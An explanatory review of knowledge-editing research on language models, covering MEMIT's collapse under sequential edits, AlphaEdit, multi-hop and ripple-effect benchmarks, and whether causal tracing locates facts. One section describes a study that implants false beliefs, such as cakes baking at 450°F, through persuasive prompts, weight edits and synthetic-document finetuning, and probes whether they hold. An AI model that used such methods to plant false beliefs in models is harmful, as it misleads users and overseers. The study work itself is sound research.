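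Making the edits in small batches only delays the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, applied MEMIT to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100 edits. Editing success and the model's general abilities held up at first, declined rapidly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20.

They traced the damage with a singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into independent input-output mappings and ranks them by strength. Keeping only the strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on general language tasks. Random changes of equal size did far more harm to the strong mappings than to the weak ones. By round 20, MEMIT had rotated the strongest directions nearly at right angles to the originals.

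Zhang and colleagues then removed the part of each update that affected the strongest directions. With this filter, MEMIT still had 83.45% efficacy on zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, made 100 at a time. This result is better evidence of a cause than the rotation alone, which could have been a side effect of the collapse.

### Making a sequence equal to a batch

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared single edits with batch editing. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed after 2,000 single edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits and preserved the model's accuracy at classifying sentiment.

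Repeated MEMIT protects only the sample of original keys in $C_0$. The key of edit 500 isn't in that sample, so edit 501 can overwrite it. One remedy is to add the keys of earlier edits to the protected set. Liu and colleagues go further and recompute the whole batch from the original weights $W_0$ after every edit. They need only two running sums:

$$A_j = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} k_i k_i^\top, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_i k_i^\top, \qquad W_j = W_0 + B_j A_j^{-1}$$

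Here $k_i$ is the key of edit $i$ and $r_i$ is its residual, measured against the original weights. The last equation is MEMIT's batch formula applied to all $j$ edits so far. The sums keep the same dimensions however many edits arrive.

They also derived upper bounds on the size of the weights after $t$ edits. If keys and residuals stay bounded, the bound grows linearly with $t$ for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that protect earlier keys, and is constant for the batch-equivalent update.

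Their worst case is easy to calculate for a layer with a single weight, where every key is 1 and every edit has the same residual $r$. The old keys have a total weight $c$. Ignoring earlier edits adds $r/(c+1)$ each time. Protecting earlier keys reduces the addition at step $s$ to $r/(c+s)$, and recomputing the batch gives a total of $rt/(c+t)$. After 10,000 edits, the total change, in multiples of $r$, is:

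| Method | $c = 1$ | $c = 15{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore earlier edits | 5,000 | 0.67 |
| Protect earlier keys | 8.8 | 0.51 |
| Recompute the batch | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The gap shrinks from very large to modest as the weight on old keys increases. The example also keeps the residual fixed, whereas MEMIT measures it again at every edit.

The bounds don't fully explain the collapse either. Shortly before models failed, their weights grew explosively rather than linearly. Liu and colleagues argue that keys and residuals can grow with the weights, so the "constants" in the bounds don't stay constant. This is plausible, but it means the theory explains the slow drift better than the final breakdown.

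On Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had a success rate of 91.3% after 10,000 single CounterFact edits, with generality of 49.0% and locality of 8.8%. These measures are stricter than those used in 2022 because each requires the right answer to be the model's top output. Generality was already only 54.4% after 1,000 edits, so the next 9,000 account for little of the shortfall in generality.

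The locality figure isn't comparable to MEMIT's 73.7% specificity on GPT-J. Even editors that leave the model's weights untouched score low on this locality measure, at most 21.6% with Llama 3 and about 12% with GPT-J. Liu and colleagues give no figure for the unedited Qwen3-8B, so the closest baseline is 11.3% after 1,000 edits. Locality fell by about a fifth from there, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%.

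Rounding errors matter over such long runs. A faster version, which updates the previous weights and matrix inverse instead of starting again from the originals, reached only 81.2% success.

The exact equivalence also requires either a single edited layer or several layers whose targets are set independently, as in the main experiments. MEMIT's original procedure doesn't meet this condition, because editing layer 3 changes the keys and residuals at layer 4. Liu and colleagues tested this case separately on Qwen3-8B, and success rates on CounterFact differed little even without the guarantee. Ordinary batch MEMIT reached 92.1%, while the sequential version reached 89.7% with targets computed from the original model and 93.8% with targets computed from the current one.

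### What MEMIT's successors changed

PMET, from 2023, changed the search for target vectors, which Liu and colleagues describe as a more precise intervention on the representations inside the MLP. Damage still accumulated. On Llama 3, PMET's success rate was 79.7% after 300 CounterFact edits made one at a time and zero after 6,000. EMMET changed the constraint on the new facts, but earlier edits still need protection to survive a long sequence. BLUE changed which layers receive the edit.

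AlphaEdit, published by Fang and colleagues in 2025, changed where an update may go. It looks for directions that the old keys don't use, called the null space of $K_0$, and confines the weight change to them with a projection matrix $P$:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P\,(K_p K_p^\top P + K_1 K_1^\top P + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

$K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. Here $\lambda$ is a small stabilizing term, not MEMIT's weight on old keys. $P$ removes every component along an old key, so the layer's outputs for those keys cannot change.

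In the worked example from the previous section, suppose the rare key $(0,1)$ is absent, so all the old keys are $(1,0)$ and the second direction is unused. With a negligible $\lambda$, AlphaEdit would make the change $(0, 2.25)$, which produces the target output for the new key $(1,1)$ without changing the old output. With the rare key included, no direction is unused. For real layers, AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused when its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ is numerically zero, and the guarantee that old outputs stay unchanged covers only the sampled keys.

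AlphaEdit lasts longer than MEMIT partly because of the projection and partly because the $K_p$ term protects earlier edits. When Liu and colleagues added the same protection to MEMIT, it also lasted for thousands of edits, although the edited model's weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On GPT-J, efficacy was 99.8% and specificity 75.7%. At 5,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity had all fallen to around 50% on all four models tested, which is the level of random ranking on CounterFact.

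At 10,000 edits, two of the models had not recovered, Llama 3 8B had partly recovered, and GPT-J's efficacy was back up to 97.8%. Further editing should not repair a ruined model, so an error in the runs or the evaluation seems more likely than a real recovery. Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. We can learn little from the Phi-3 result, because the unedited model already ranked answers almost at random in the tests. Gemma-2, however, rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which may break the assumption that a weight change adds directly to that state. MEMIT relies on the same assumption.

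General abilities declined as well. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, the model also did much worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous.

The generated text was poor even at 2,000 edits, where the main scores matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to a fault in the released text-generation code. Replacing that code largely fixed the unedited models' output, but the edited models' output was still incoherent.

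## What does a successful edit show about what a model knows and where it stores it?

A successful edit shows that the model gives the new object when a prompt names the subject and the relation. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reason with the new fact. It is also weak evidence of where the old fact was stored, because edits often work in layers where causal tracing finds no sign of it.

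### Facts that run one way

Meng and colleagues give "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as another pair that needs two edits. MEMIT computes a key from the subject of a sentence, so editing the first fact changes what the layer returns for Tim Cook's key. A prompt about the CEO of Apple produces Apple's key instead, and the $C_0$ term in the formula preserves the layer's output for other keys.

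The formula counts any change for another subject as an error, even when the new fact logically requires one. Editing a fact about Tim Cook can therefore alter answers about Apple only if the rest of the model derives the consequence. Meng and colleagues also left spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematics, and linguistic and procedural knowledge outside MEMIT's scope.

### Using an edited fact as a step in reasoning

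If an editor changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model's answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the *MQuAKE* test from such multi-hop questions. They took chains of two to four facts from the database Wikidata, kept those whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and changed one or more facts in each chain. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly.

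One part of the test uses invented changes, and the other uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. Zhong and colleagues first edited GPT-J for one question at a time, making at most four edits per question. The percentages are from their corrected 2024 version. In the last column, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Changes and editor | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, with reasoning |
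|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, unedited model | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Invented, MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Invented, ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| Invented, MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Real, unedited model | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Real, MEND | 99.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| Real, ROME | 100.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| Real, MEMIT | 100.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

MEMIT had the best recall on the invented changes but close to the worst multi-hop accuracy. Most of the loss in accuracy was already there with a handful of edits, so the number of edits wasn't the main cause. Inserting the edits for 3,000 questions at once lowered MEMIT's accuracy with reasoning further, from 11.8% to 5.4%.

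The unedited scores are a generous baseline, though, because GPT-J may have read who the prime minister's wife was and so could answer without combining two facts. No training text contains the answer to a question built on an invented fact. Part of the drop from 40.5% to 7.0% therefore probably reflects GPT-J's weak reasoning. Weak reasoning can't explain everything, because MEND kept most of the unedited model's accuracy on the real changes when the model reasoned in writing. Zhong and colleagues suspected that MEND was unusually good at relations such as head of state.

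They concluded that existing editors were hard-coding facts instead of integrating them into the model's knowledge. Their alternative, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a searchable list instead of changing the weights. It has the model split a question into smaller ones and checks each partial answer against the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions about invented changes, but only 14.2% when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions.

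### Consequences that should follow, and facts that should stay

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should also list Prince as that person's sibling (logical generalization). It should update its answers about the professions of Prince's siblings and about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince (two kinds of composition). Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same (relation specificity).

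Their benchmark, RippleEdits, scores only edits that worked, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model got right before the edit. With GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 29.0% on logical generalization and 35.3% and 39.1% on the two kinds of composition. Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. *ChainEdit* (2025), which presents a later method, still calls logical generalization the most challenging category.

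MEMIT's relation specificity was only 39.1%, so after an edit the model got most of the other tested facts about the same subject wrong. CounterFact's specificity test doesn't detect this damage because it only covers different subjects. One likely cause is that the key identifies the subject and not the relation, so a new value can affect every question about that subject. But MEND, which doesn't use subject keys, did slightly worse at 34.4%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

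Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On average this beat ROME by more than 10 points with GPT-NeoX and by 29 points with LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model. These models could therefore draw many of the right conclusions from a fact in the prompt, and failed more often when ROME had written the fact into their weights. Cohen and colleagues did not run this comparison for MEMIT.

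### Do edits work through shortcuts?

Liu, Xu and colleagues argued in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) that locate-then-edit methods resemble adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change that forces a chosen output. An edit might likewise link a name to a word without the model processing the meaning of the sentence that connects them.

They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using nine methods, including MEMIT. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They prompted the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" would now be wrong.

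After MEMIT applied edits from CounterFact to Llama, the model gave the new object 98.2% of the time for the original sentence and 69.4% of the time for its negation. Similarly, after an edit built from "is not English", the model still completed the positive sentence with "English" in 81.5% of cases.

The second result is less surprising given how MEMIT works. The edit acts at "Darrieux", before the model reaches "is" or "is not", so only later computation can account for the negation.

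The first result would be stronger if the main results included an unedited model for comparison, since that model might complete the original negated sentence with "French" just as readily. The failure also depended heavily on the data. On a fourth dataset, WikiCounterfact, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new object for 77.5% of positive sentences and only 6.2% of negated ones. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

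In a second test, which avoids the difficulty with negation, Liu and colleagues asked the edited Qwen model to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, the model produced the new CounterFact object 93.4% of the time but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. A model that had merely become more likely to say "English" after Darrieux's name would behave like this. However, the correct answer was always "true", so a general tendency to answer "false" would also lower the score.

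### How deeply does a model believe an edit?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of making a model believe something false. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Each fact came with a story several paragraphs long about a world in which it was true.

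The first method was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written by Claude. The second was AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT; the researchers did not test MEMIT itself. The third was synthetic document finetuning. Another model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the story, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

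One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used the claim by asking it for smart-oven code, safety advice for commercial kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether the belief held up by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to criticise a text containing the claim, and having Claude argue against the claim over four turns.

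AlphaEdit did poorly on all these tests. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Prompted models used the false facts in their work but tended to abandon them when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents used the false facts and mostly defended them, except for the most absurd ones.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. After prompting or document training, these probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, trained with implanted facts among its examples, could still distinguish most of the false facts from genuine knowledge, but not the most plausible ones implanted by document training. Distinguishing an implanted fact does not prove that the model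 disbelieves it, since the probe may be detecting some other trace of the training documents.

The comparison probably puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence edits with a subject, an old object and a new one. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" had too little context for the model to connect it with the rest of the story. Adding context made the key noisier, because the hidden state at the subject's last token also reflects the words before it. Trying many rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help. The results are good evidence that single-fact editors work poorly for implanting a complex story, but weaker evidence about how well they implant an isolated fact, such as an athlete's sport.

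### Does tracing show where to edit?

MEMIT's design rests on the plausible assumption that causal tracing shows where the model recalls facts, and that those layers are therefore the ones to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that for many of them the tracing effect peaked outside the layers MEMIT edits, sometimes near the bottom of the model and sometimes around layers 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at several layers.

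They measured an edit's success as the rise in the new object's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, an edit should work better at layers where the fact's tracing effect is large. For ROME at layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

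The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variance is probably the gap between the last layer tested and the rest. ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer, which left little variance for tracing to explain.

The results for MEMIT are a better test, because its success varied more. Hase and colleagues applied it to five layers at a time and to five different tasks, some of them designed to resemble tracing more closely:

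| Aim of the MEMIT edit | Variance explained by layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model give a false answer | 67.7% | 0.1 points |
| Make it give the answer it gave under noise | 21.2% | 0.6 points |
| Make the true answer less likely | 92.5% | 0.0 points |
| Make the true answer more likely | 90.5% | 0.1 points |
| Make it give the true answer despite noise | 34.5% | 0.9 points |

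Even when layer choice left most of the variance unexplained, tracing explained less than one additional point. The largest gain across all the editing methods and tasks was 3.2 points, for fine-tuning five layers to give the true answer despite noise. That task has little practical use, but it matches tracing most closely.

To check whether facts are spread so widely that any layer holds part of them, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, tracing still added only 0.2 points.

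Their explanation relies on the hidden state being a running sum, which lets an edit at one layer override what other layers contribute. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They noted that this leaves a puzzle. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the sum.

The result from Hase and colleagues undermines the explanation that MEMIT works because it edits each fact where the model stores it. It doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong, because tracing tests where the model carries information about a fact, and the best place to change the answer may be somewhere else. Averaged tracing results also helped identify the subject's last token as a place to edit, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Nor does the result show that MEMIT's layers are a bad choice. MEMIT edits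 the same range of layers for every fact, and it did considerably worse when it edited late layers. Hase and colleagues recommend always editing early-to-middle layers, whatever tracing shows for the individual fact.

The evidence comes from short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters. It is also about whole layers, so a method that localizes facts more finely might still predict which edits succeed.

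### Does a working edit show where knowledge is?

People also often make the reverse inference, that if changing a component changes a behaviour, the component must have been responsible for it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then shifted the output of those heads to make the model's answers more truthful.

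When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, randomly chosen sets did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to training all the heads. Of 24 individual heads chosen at random, five matched the result of the full training on their own. The original intervention had worked far less well on random heads, which had looked like strong evidence that the selected heads were special.

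The first comparison therefore measured how well one editing method suited the selected heads, not where truthfulness was located. An edit supports a claim about location only if it beats the best edits available elsewhere. Wang and Veitch studied attention heads and truthfulness, not facts in MLP layers, but ROME's results across layers point the same way. If an edit succeeds more than 96% of the time at nearly every layer tested, success at layer 6 can't show that the fact was stored there.

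### Can an MLP be a memory for facts?

This dispute leaves open whether MLP layers can store facts in the way MEMIT assumes. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building such a layer instead of examining a trained one. A Hebbian memory strengthens the connections between a key and its value, as the outer-product memories of the 1970s did. The method draws some of the MLP's weights at random and computes the rest from a list of facts with a formula, without gradient descent.

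They count a fact as stored if the layer's output $y_i$ for key $k_i$ has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other:

$$v_{f(i)}^\top y_i > \max_{j \neq f(i)} v_j^\top y_i$$

Here $f(i)$ is the index of the value that belongs to key $i$. This condition is weaker than ROME's constraint, which requires one exact output vector. Interference between facts is harmless as long as the right value still ranks first.

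For $F$ facts, the construction needs a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$, which is the best possible rate. The logarithm appears because picking one value out of $F$ takes about $\log_2 F$ bits. For 10,000 facts, that is about 13 bits each, or 133,000 bits in total, while each matrix that MEMIT edits in GPT-J has about 67 million entries. The comparison is rough, because the layer also uses those entries for everything else it does. Still, it suggests that MEMIT's problems come from interference with existing computation and begin well before a layer reaches its storage capacity.

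Garcia and colleagues also showed that transformer blocks can use these constructed layers to recall facts, and that researchers can edit the facts without retraining. These results make MEMIT's description of an MLP as an editable memory more credible. They don't show that ordinary training organizes an MLP the same way, because researchers know every key and value in a constructed layer, whereas MEMIT has to use samples of text to estimate what a trained layer holds.

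### Could such edits replace fine-tuning?

Contrary to what Meng and colleagues hoped, the evidence from 2025 favours fine-tuning for implanting beliefs that a model uses and maintains when challenged, provided the training text is varied enough. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one story instead of 40,000 varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of wider use. MEMIT uses even less varied text, since it searches for a target vector using one sentence with different random prefixes.

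For this kind of fine-tuning, generating about 20 million tokens of documents for one false fact cost roughly $80, before any training. MEMIT took under three seconds per fact on the much smaller GPT-J. Document training also has its own problem with specificity. In its basic form, it led models to bring up the implanted fact when answering only distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting each document with a special tag that the model was not trained to produce, but the final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original did.
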